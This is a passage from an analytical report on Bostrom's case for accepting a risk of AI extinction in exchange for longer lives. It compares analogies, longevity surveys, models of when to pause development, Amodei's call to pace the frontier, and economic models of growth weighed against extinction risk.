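Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects this analogy and names them among those who use it. A roulette player who wins only keeps the life they already had.

The heart patient in Bostrom's own analogy can expect to live for several more months without surgery. The daily risk of a fatal heart attack is small, but it accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but a patient who survives it can expect many years in better health. Bostrom says the choice depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they value later years and how much better those years would be. He makes the same point by changing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

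For an individual, surgery is the better analogy, because everyone alive will die eventually and the gamble offers a benefit to those who survive it. But the patient in the example is close to death, while the average person has 40 years left. A closer match would be a healthy 30-year-old considering an operation that would stop them from ageing but had a one in 20 chance of killing them. The arithmetic still favours the operation, but the decision is harder, and few people would call the 30-year-old reckless for refusing.

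Russian roulette is a better comparison for humanity as a whole. Humanity doesn't die of old age as individuals do, because children replace their parents. If it declines the gamble, everyone now alive will die over the next century or so, but humanity will continue. Bostrom lists other threats to its survival, which he expects to grow as new technologies arrive. As with the rescue argument, these threats would have to carry more than a 5% risk of extinction before humanity resembled his heart patient. Roulette is still an imperfect comparison, because humanity would gain something by surviving the gamble.

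Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that ordinary medical research will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would strengthen the case for waiting, but says it has been slow so far. In the go/no-go model, the omission matters little when the risk of extinction is 5%. A person should refuse the gamble only if ordinary research had more than about a 95% chance of bringing the same 1,400 years of life as superintelligence (own arithmetic).

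Another objection, from one critic, was that a utilitarian planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform the decision whoever makes it. But this operation would have eight billion patients, and he leaves open whether all of them have to agree.

### What people want besides more years

The same critic objected that people's preferences are not sums of life-years. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

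Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He answered that a parent's concern for a child may be a reason to launch later, but the child's concern for an ageing parent is a reason to launch earlier. As for understanding the world, he said that most people already live among devices and institutions they can't explain, and that AI could help by explaining them better. He did not counter the wish that the world should not end. He wrote that it would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside for possible future work.

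That last preference matters most to the gamble. A second critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. The critic argued that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though nobody's life would be shorter. If so, living people care whether humanity continues, and an analysis of what is good for them should include that preference.

Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on making life pleasant now, and they leave debts to later generations. The critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

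The disagreement is about how large D is. If every year counts equally, people would have to value humanity's future at hundreds of times their own lives to reverse the result, and Bostrom's evidence suggests that most don't. But if they discount later years, 10 or 15 times is enough, and his evidence doesn't rule that out.

The second critic also applied the calculation to earlier generations. People in 1700 who believed in an elixir of youth could have used the same formula to accept a 90% risk of extinction, which would have left only a 10% chance that any of us would be born. Most of us are probably glad they never had that option, but on a strict person-affecting view they would have done nothing wrong by taking it, since people who are never born lose nothing.

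### Would most people refuse?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and thinks they would more likely find the question crazy.

Surveys on longevity test only half of this claim, because respondents don't have to accept a risk of death to get the extra years. Their answers depend heavily on whether they are promised good health. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, mention an earlier poll in which 60% of respondents chose a lifespan of 80 years, the shortest offered. When they stipulated good health in their own survey, interest in much longer lives rose about tenfold. According to *Bridging expectations and science*, a review that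 quotes their figures, 79.7% wanted to live past 120 if they would stay healthy in body and mind, and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely. Without that guarantee, 65.3% preferred to live only to 85.

Other surveys found less enthusiasm. *To Live or Die* cites a study in which 74.2% of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia did not want to reach 100. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, 25.7% of respondents chose to live indefinitely and 23.7% an extra 100 youthful years. Readers discussing *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a forum post about a similar poll, suggested the wording explains much of the variation. A question that mentions people's eighties and nineties may remind respondents of illnesses they have seen in others. Some people may also want to know whether they could still choose to die.

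The surveys that stipulate good health are the most relevant, because the transformed future includes it. They suggest that at least a large minority, and perhaps a majority, want the longer life that the gamble offers. On a simple count of years, even a fairly modest wish for more life would justify a large risk. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 and would like to reach 120 would have 90 more years instead of 40, and so could accept a risk of up to 56%. If such people would refuse even a 1% risk, they must be very averse to risk, care about something other than their own years, or not believe they would get the extra years.

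The little evidence on risk tends to support Häggström's view. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The chance of dying on a commercial flight is about one in 30 million, so a 5% risk is 1.5 million times higher. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust. But the researchers did not ask what risk people would accept in return for a cure for ageing, and people accept risks in surgery that they would not accept on a flight.

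Even people who find the arithmetic convincing may hesitate. *Mourning a life without AI* estimates that its author will live for billions of years on average, because superintelligence might go well. Yet the author would be very scared to press a button that had a 60% chance of killing them and a 15% chance of sending them to a utopia for billions of years. That risk is 12 times the one in the gamble, so this fear is no evidence of how the author would feel about a 5% risk.

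Häggström may well be right that most people would refuse the gamble, but a direct survey would have to state both the 95% chance of success and the 5% risk of extinction. Many respondents would replace the 95% with their own, lower estimate of what AI companies will deliver. If they refused, we would learn about their trust in those companies, but little about whether a 5% risk is too high for the future the gamble offers.

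People might refuse the gamble even if Bostrom's model implies that they should accept it. A defender could argue that they are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose taking a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people long lives. At 5% the risk is much lower, but the objection still holds to some extent. If most people would reject a choice that a model of their interests favors, they may be mistaken, or the model may leave out something they care about. Bostrom's model leaves out at least the survival of humanity.

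### Analysis or advice?

Bostrom sets the impartial standpoint aside and says that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any particular policy. In the online discussion, he added that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more complex view, or one of the views represented in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do.

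Critics fear that readers will miss these limits. Häggström calls the passage that sets aside future generations "a kind of deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which Bostrom could advance the bold claim that we should hurry towards superintelligence and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from particular assumptions. He also thinks Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, since a disaster might come before the second is finished.

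Bostrom conceded that people would probably quote the paper in this way, as they had much of his other work. He said he was not good at staying on message and that trying much harder might destroy whatever value his work has. He also defended working out what follows from a single moral theory as normal practice in philosophy. His earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal perspective.

The defence is fair with respect to the method, and the paper's subtitle does include the words "existing people". But some of the wording is stronger than the method justifies. Bostrom writes in the conclusion that "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery, without adding that this holds only if we count just the people alive today. A reader who remembers only that sentence and the 97% limit will come away with advice the model can't support.

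Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause before using it fully, rather than launching as soon as possible. He sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The go/no-go model can't produce this recommendation, because its only alternative to launching immediately is never launching.

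## Build now or wait, for the young and the old

People could also wait to build advanced AI until it is safer. Bostrom uses a *timing model* to work out when waiting is worthwhile. In the model, safety research reduces the risk from AI each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. At a 5% risk, the best launch date for someone who counts only years of life depends heavily on how likely they are to die soon. A healthy 20-year-old and their grandmother can therefore want launch dates decades apart, even if they agree on all the facts.

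### When a delay pays

As in the go/no-go model, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before the launch and after a successful one, and Bostrom keeps them at 2.5% and 0.07%. Let p be the chance that AI would kill everyone if it were launched today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. (This is a continuous rate, so a risk that falls by a fraction g each year has r = −ln(1 − g). A yearly fall of 10% gives an r of 0.105.) A first short delay raises life expectancy if

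p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

The right-hand side is the harm from waiting, which is the extra chance per year of dying because the new medicine hasn't arrived. The left-hand side is the benefit of waiting. Most of it is p × r, the yearly fall in the risk from AI. The smaller term, p × m₀, accounts for people who die during the wait but would have died in a failed launch anyway.

At a 5% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if r is above 0.46, meaning safety work cuts the risk by more than about 37% a year (own arithmetic). That would bring it from 5% to a little over 3% in the first year. The best choice is to launch at once if progress is what Bostrom calls "moderate" (a 10% cut a year), and to wait 6.8 months if it is "brisk" (50%). At 99% a year, the best delay is slightly shorter, at 5.9 months, because researchers would finish most of the work sooner.

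In the model, long delays make sense only when the risk starts much higher. If it starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. At the newer survey median of 10%, a delay is worthwhile if safety work cuts the risk by about 20% a year (this report's calculation).

### How many people die each year

These results depend on the 2.5% death rate, which is much higher than the real one. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. The 2.5% rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but only by spreading deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

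Only the present death rate matters for deciding whether to start waiting. At a death rate of 0.75%, a delay is worthwhile if safety work cuts a 5% risk by about 12% a year, instead of 37%. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be a little over two years instead of seven months (own arithmetic). Moderate progress, cutting the risk by 10% a year, would not quite justify a delay at a 5% risk but would more than justify one at a 10% risk.

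The lower death rate won't apply for long. From the person-affecting standpoint, each year of waiting means more deaths than the one before, because the people alive now are getting older. The difference is small over a year or two but would be very large over several decades.

### A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects successful AI to give everyone. Waiting for AI therefore adds nothing to their death rate (m₀ − m₁ = 0), so they gain from a delay if safety improves at all. They gain slightly even if it doesn't, since a launch today would expose them to a 5% risk without making them less likely to die this year.

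This changes as they age. Suppose that over the next 20 years their yearly chance of dying doubles to 0.14%, while safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year. The risk from AI would then be down to 0.6%, and waiting longer would stop benefiting them at about that point (own arithmetic). For the average person in Bostrom's model, the same rate of progress favors launching today.

Death rates at 80 vary with sex, country and health, but 5% a year is a round figure for illustration. At that rate, safety work would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 61% a year for even a short delay to improve an 80-year-old's chance of survival. A full year's delay could at best break even, and only by removing the risk completely, because the 80-year-old's chance of surviving the wait is 95%, the same as their chance of surviving an immediate launch. A patient with about a year to live should want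 AI at once at any realistic rate of safety progress.

The table shows the results for a 5% risk, assuming that each death rate stays constant (own arithmetic from Bostrom's formula).

| Yearly chance of dying | Yearly cut in AI risk needed for a delay to pay | Best delay if the risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (healthy 20-year-old) | Any | No limit until their death rate rises |
| 0.75% (world today) | 12% | 2.4 years |
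| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 37% | 7 months |
| 5% (illustrative 80-year-old) | 61% | None |

From a selfish point of view, both the young and the old should accept a 5% risk if they want the extra years and the alternative is never building AI. But their interests conflict over whether to take the gamble now or wait.

Bostrom warns that if people who are neither old nor sick make the decision, they might put off the launch for decades. By then, others of the same age and health could have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

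### Health, money and patience

Like old age, illness raises the chance of dying during the wait. Poverty can do the same, and a poor person's life might also improve much more after a successful launch.

Suppose AI would make a healthy 20-year-old's life ten times better. If every year of life counts equally, this improvement makes surprisingly little difference to whether they should wait. Safety work would have to cut the risk by only 1.2% a year to justify a delay, because someone who expects 1,400 of these better years loses little by starting them a year later.

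People who care less about the distant future have more reason to hurry. With a 3% yearly discount rate, a comfortable 20-year-old whose life would become 20% better gains from waiting if the risk falls by at least 7% a year. For a poor 20-year-old whose life would become ten times better, the risk must fall by at least 41% a year (own arithmetic from Bostrom's formulas). A poor and impatient 20-year-old can therefore have as much reason to hurry as the average person in Bostrom's model.

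This assumes that the benefits would reach poor people. One of Bostrom's readers doubted that they would, because rich people or rich countries might keep the new medicine for themselves. Someone who expects to be left out would face the risk of extinction without getting the benefits, so they would have no reason to want AI sooner.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Safety work has so far reduced the risk at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects progress to be much faster just after AGI becomes technically possible. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would later slow again.

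He divides the time into a first phase, before anyone can build AGI, and a second, when developers have it but hold back from using it widely. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in the first phase. In the second, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

If the risk is 5% when AGI arrives, the best pause is 3.6 months, the full length of the fastest stage, which lowers the risk to about 3.5%. This assumes a death rate of 2.5%. If we use the present rate of 0.75% and simply count years of life, it is better to wait through the next stage too, for a total of 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 2.6%. For the illustrative 80-year-old, the best pause is about 2.4 months by our own calculation.

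Nearly everyone would therefore gain from pausing for a couple of months at that moment, except people very close to death. The young and the old disagree mainly about what to do afterwards. This is a good argument for the second half of Bostrom's advice, which is to pause before using the technology fully.

The case for reaching AGI quickly is weaker. Bostrom also lets people choose how long the first phase lasts. If AGI would normally take ten years and the risk is 5%, the best plan is to skip the first phase and pause for 3.6 months, which means launching 9.7 years early. In this calculation, going faster loses ten years of ordinary safety work but creates no new danger. In practice, companies in a hurry might build systems that are harder to understand or fix. The plan also works only if developers pause once they have a hugely valuable product. A healthy 20-year-old, who loses almost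 nothing by waiting, has no reason to skip the first phase.

Nobody would know the exact risk either. In another version of the model, the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and learns more from a series of safety tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. Even when the true risk is 5%, the average delay is between five months and two years in seven of the eight scenarios, because it takes time to rule out a much higher risk. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to stop when results are bad.

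Death rates may also change during the wait. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, which would favour a shorter pause, while effective treatments for ageing would favour a longer one. Bostrom estimates that if age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

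### Giving priority to the worse off

Averaging across everyone alive counts an extra year of life equally, whoever gets it. *Prioritarians* think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are ill or old may not survive a delay.

Suppose a group has nine healthy 20-year-olds and one 80-year-old, with the death rates used above. If all ten count equally, the group gains from a delay when safety work cuts a 5% risk by more than 9% a year. If the 80-year-old's interests count three times as much as anyone else's, the threshold rises to 21% (own arithmetic).

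But the 80-year-old isn't obviously the worst off. They have the fewest years left, though they have already lived 60 more than the others. Bostrom thinks years already lived are the wrong measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because they have lived less.

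He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, he suggests, people now around 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and those much older than 80 have already outlived most of their generation. This again gives extra weight to the old. In poor countries, many children die in infancy, so it is less clear which age group has the shortest expected lifespan. People in poor countries are younger on average but have fewer years left than people in rich countries, which strengthens the case for an earlier launch.

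All of this measures how long people would live without AI. If the launch fails, however, today's children will have the shortest lives. Someone who wants above all to prevent very short lives could therefore give priority to the worse off and still favor a delay.

### If seventy years are enough

On the "full cup" view, years of life beyond about 70 add little, which changes the disagreement between the young and the old. An 80-year-old then has no strong reason to hurry, because the 1,400 years they might miss by dying during the wait would add almost nothing. They also have little to lose if the launch fails, though they might still want AI to make their remaining years healthier.

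A 20-year-old still has 50 of those first 70 years ahead. A 5% risk of extinction would take away up to 2.5 of them on average, while successful AI would add only a better quality of life and some protection against dying young. The young also become the worse-off group because they might never reach 70, and prioritarians would therefore give their interests more weight. Bostrom accepts that on this view the best launch date would be significantly later.

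His objection that healthy people might want to go on living well after 70 is a good reply to the claim that later years are worth nothing, but it is weaker against the milder claim that a 20-year-old's death is worse than an 80-year-old's. Many people would accept the milder claim. The timing model counts the two deaths as equal losses, since AI could have given either person another 1,400 years. If the 80-year-old in the group of ten counted for a third as much as each of the others, the group would gain from a delay whenever safety work cut the risk by more than about 3% a year (own arithmetic). Whether existing people gain from a delay therefore depends on how we weigh the old against the young as well as on how fast AI becomes safer.

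### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants this even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two", used to make AI safer, could greatly reduce the risk.

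At the present death rate, about 124 million people, or 1.5% of everyone alive, would die during a two-year delay. If successful AI would have immediately prevented all these deaths, the delay must cut the extinction risk by more than about 1.5 percentage points to save lives on balance. A 5% risk would have to fall below 3.5%, so safety work would need to cut it by about 16% a year (own arithmetic).

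That seems a modest requirement if Amodei is right that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk. The delay may also cause fewer deaths than estimated, because he wants to slow AI development without halting it. Doctors and researchers could keep using existing models in the meantime, and some of the deaths might happen even without a delay. But with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, nearly 5% of people would die in two years, so the delay would have to remove almost all of the risk. The choice of death rate alone can determine whether Amodei's proposal is good for people alive today.

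In December 2026, two critics argued that he was asking for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. But the expected death toll from a 5% extinction risk equals only about six and a half years of ordinary deaths, so among people alive today, a longer delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the entire risk. A healthy 20-year-old could gain from a ten-year delay, since their chance of dying in that time is only about 0.7% at today's rate. Such a delay would be justified for everyone only if the starting risk were higher or we gave some weight to later generations. One of Bostrom's readers reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that they should wait at least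 four years longer in every case.

The other critic, Häggström (2026), thought Anthropic's first concrete step was too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. If this added 14 days to the development of each of six more generations of models, the total delay would be 12 weeks. About 14 million people die in that time, so the policy would have to cut the extinction risk by at least 0.17 percentage points to offset those deaths (own arithmetic). That is a very small reduction, but Häggström argues that two weeks would achieve hardly anything.

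All these calculations treat a pause as simply waiting, but a badly managed pause could increase the risk. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and that computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden leap in AI when the pause ended. Pausing too early could make people less willing to pause later, and a temporary ban could become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. Any added risk has to be subtracted from the benefit, so a two-year pause that made AI two percentage points safer but added one point of risk elsewhere would cause more deaths than it prevented.

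He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He estimates the current lead at a few months, which may be enough for the 3.6-month pause in his model. A delay of a year or two would probably require several companies, and perhaps the United States and China, to slow down together.

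## Jones's model of economic growth against extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mostly in years of life, while economists more often start with income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for much faster economic growth. If AI only raises incomes, a 5% risk may be acceptable or far too high, depending on how much people who are already well off gain from becoming richer. If AI also halves death rates, a 5% risk is acceptable in every case Jones tried.

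### How long to leave the AI running

Jones imagines a planner who chooses how many years to run an advanced AI before switching it off. While it runs, consumption (what each person spends on goods and services) grows by 10% a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive as soon as the planner has chosen the number of years. If humanity survives, people live at the new standard from then on.

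Let g be the yearly growth and δ the yearly risk. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity's chance of survival is e^(−δT). An extra year raises consumption by a proportion g but adds a risk δ of losing everything. The planner should keep going until

v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

*The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones's 2023 working paper, uses US figures to value a year of life. A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

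With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. Under logarithmic utility, which counts every doubling of consumption equally, as the Kelly rule does for wealth, the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to consumption, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before that ratio reaches ten.

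Jones also tries utility functions in which the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, using higher values of γ in the formula that Bostrom applied to length of life. The table shows his results for a yearly risk of 1%.

| Utility | Growth in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
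| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones admits that the 1% yearly risk is made up, and the model's conclusion depends heavily on it. At 2%, g/δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even under logarithmic utility.

The table gives the total risk at which it is best to stop, but someone whose only alternative was no AI at all would accept more. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a total risk of 5% allows about five years of growth, which raises consumption by 67%. That is better than no AI in all three cases, though only barely when γ is 3. If the risk is 2% a year, the same total risk allows half as many years of growth, and the planner should refuse it in all three cases (own arithmetic).

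### The fourth television

In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) explains why the results differ so much by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone. People with high living standards would rather have more years in which to enjoy them.

With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the wellbeing from one year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. The average American's wellbeing is therefore 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, multiplying their consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of each year, while extinction would reduce that value to zero.

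If consumption would otherwise stay the same, the average American should accept at most a 14% risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. The limit is below 4% for someone four times as rich and 57% for someone with a quarter of the average (own arithmetic). Jones also concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people.

The formula fails for the very poor, however. It rates life as worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, yet many people who live on less plainly want to stay alive. Jones mentions a related limit from the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption. People would give up all their consumption to stay alive, because they can't consume anything if they die.

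The ceiling of 7 is also questionable. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that explains and extends Jones's paper, reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that someone with unlimited wealth can live better today than 1,000 years ago, because there are better things to buy. If AI invented enough new goods to raise the ceiling from 7 to 8, the average American's limit would rise from 14% to 25% (own arithmetic). Many of the benefits people expect from AI are things no one can buy now, so Jones's more cautious results are less secure.

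### Trading life for life

The second model in the working paper is closer to the gamble because the planner chooses once between never building advanced AI and building it at a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once, which Jones calls a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off risk the planner should accept.

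| Utility | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited wealth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If AI only makes people richer, the planner should accept a 5% risk when utility is nearly logarithmic and refuse it when γ is 3. At γ = 2, the risk is slightly too high in exchange for 10% growth but acceptable in exchange for unlimited wealth. If AI also halves mortality, a 5% risk is well below the limit in every row.

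When γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature focuses on values above 1.

Houlden uses a simple calculation to show why lower mortality matters so much. Someone who has a 1% yearly chance of dying, and also discounts later years by 1% a year, has the equivalent of 50 full years ahead (1/0.02). Halving their mortality raises this to 66.7 years (1/0.015). Even if extra wealth is worth nothing to them, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, in exchange. Extinction takes years away and medicine adds them, so the two can be compared year for year, while extra income adds very little to the wellbeing of people who are already rich.

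When γ is 3, growth therefore adds almost nothing to the limits in the last two columns. Halving mortality would justify a 25.4% risk even without faster growth. The planner should accept a 5% risk if AI brought 10% growth and cut the death rate by only about 6%, which would add roughly seven years to a 100-year life (own arithmetic). The columns with lower mortality describe the transformed future better than the other two, since that future includes an end to most disease and ageing.

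In his slides, Jones says that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. In the working paper, he explains that the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he acknowledges that many people instinctively disagree. Anyone who considers extinction worse, as people who take the species-relative standpoint do, should set a lower maximum risk than the one in the table.

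### Whose welfare the planner counts

In the simple model, the planner cares about a population of constant size forever, including future people. But population size and the discount rate cancel out, because everyone who would lose from extinction would also gain from growth in the same proportion. A selfish person with the same γ would switch off the AI at the same time as the planner.

In the second model, the planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. This is close to the impartial standpoint, except that it gives less weight to wellbeing at later dates and leaves out other beings, such as AI systems.

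The same table also applies from the person-affecting standpoint, which counts only people alive today. Jones's formula depends only on the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate, which he sets at one percentage point, so a planner who ignored future births and discounted by 1% a year would get the same limits. But this reading implies a remaining life expectancy of 100 years, which is much too high for the average living person.

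The two readings diverge when later people get more weight. Jones lowers the discount rate until the planner values future wellbeing almost as much as present wellbeing. At γ = 3, the highest acceptable extinction risk for unlimited wealth without health benefits falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, partly because more future wellbeing is at stake and partly because ordinary growth would eventually have made later generations rich anyway.

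If mortality is halved, however, the limit rises from 27% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Jones shows that the effect is still large without this endless growth. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, a planner who didn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. The gap between 50% and 91% is a good reason not to rely on the higher figure unless one thinks a larger population is better in itself.

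### Growth without AI, and time for safety

In Jones's simple model, there is no economic growth while the AI is off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. By this report's own calculation, at γ = 2 even the first year of AI is not worth its risk unless the planner discounts the future by more than 7% a year. Ordinary growth makes less difference if AI brings 30% growth instead of 10%.

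He then looks at a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI is running. The pause increased the value of the future only when extra consumption kept its value fairly well, and then only if the planner discounted the future at a low rate or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The largest increase was 3.27%. In the other cases, the pause reduced the value of the future by about 0.4%, because people had to wait for the benefits of growth. Houlden warns against taking these figures too literally.

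Finally, he lets the planner choose how long to pause while safety work reduces the yearly risk by 10% or 20% a year. His original results included pauses of five and 13 years. At a 10% rate of progress, these would reduce the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. The pause was longer when the planner gave more weight to the future, because waiting then meant a smaller loss. When the value of extra consumption fell quickly as consumption rose, he found no reason to pause.

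In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best pause overall. With the error corrected, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases, although he left the original table in the post. The old results are therefore poor evidence that a planner with a high γ should never wait.

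Jones's second model suggests the opposite if we add the option to delay. Suppose the one-off extinction risk starts at 5% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. At γ = 2, if AI would raise growth to 10% but leave mortality unchanged, the best delay is about 14 years, which lowers the risk to about 1.2%. If AI would also halve mortality, launching at once is narrowly better than waiting (own arithmetic). The results differ because well-off people lose little by waiting for more wealth, while some people who need better medicine will die before it arrives.

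### A far lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more restrictive answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, a discount rate of 3%, and an AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, their planner should build the AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. A 5% risk is about 18 times that limit. The limit rises to 45% under logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% at γ = 2.

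They also consider extinction that comes later, for example because an AI that starts out serving people cannot correct its goals as circumstances change. If extinction is certain, the planner in their main case should accept it only if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes control. With logarithmic utility, 42 years is enough. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner in the main case should never build the AI.

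This planner counts discounted human wellbeing at every future date and gives no weight to the wellbeing of AI systems. The basic formula uses average wellbeing, so it ignores the number of people, but Growiec and Prettner show that a lower discount rate can account for a growing population. Their limit therefore reflects the wellbeing of both present and future humans, but it includes no separate value for humanity's survival.

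Their limit is much lower than Jones's even though their γ is below 2, which should make the planner accept more risk. One reason is that their AI doesn't reduce ordinary mortality. A more important reason is that their model values life more highly. They measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For an average American, that would be about $17 million.

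If we replace this value with Jones's six and keep their other assumptions, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and a 5% risk becomes acceptable (own arithmetic). Jones's figure has better support because it matches what US agencies use to set safety rules. But those rules deal with small risks to separate people. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, because new generations can replace people who die one at a time. That would justify a limit below 16%, though not necessarily one as low as 0.28%.

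They also doubt that AI could make up for its risk by protecting us from other threats. They estimate humanity's expected lifespan under natural dangers alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by a factor of ten or a hundred. If they are right, AI could remove only a small yearly risk, which weakens Aaronson's hope that it might rescue us.

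### Paying to reduce the risk

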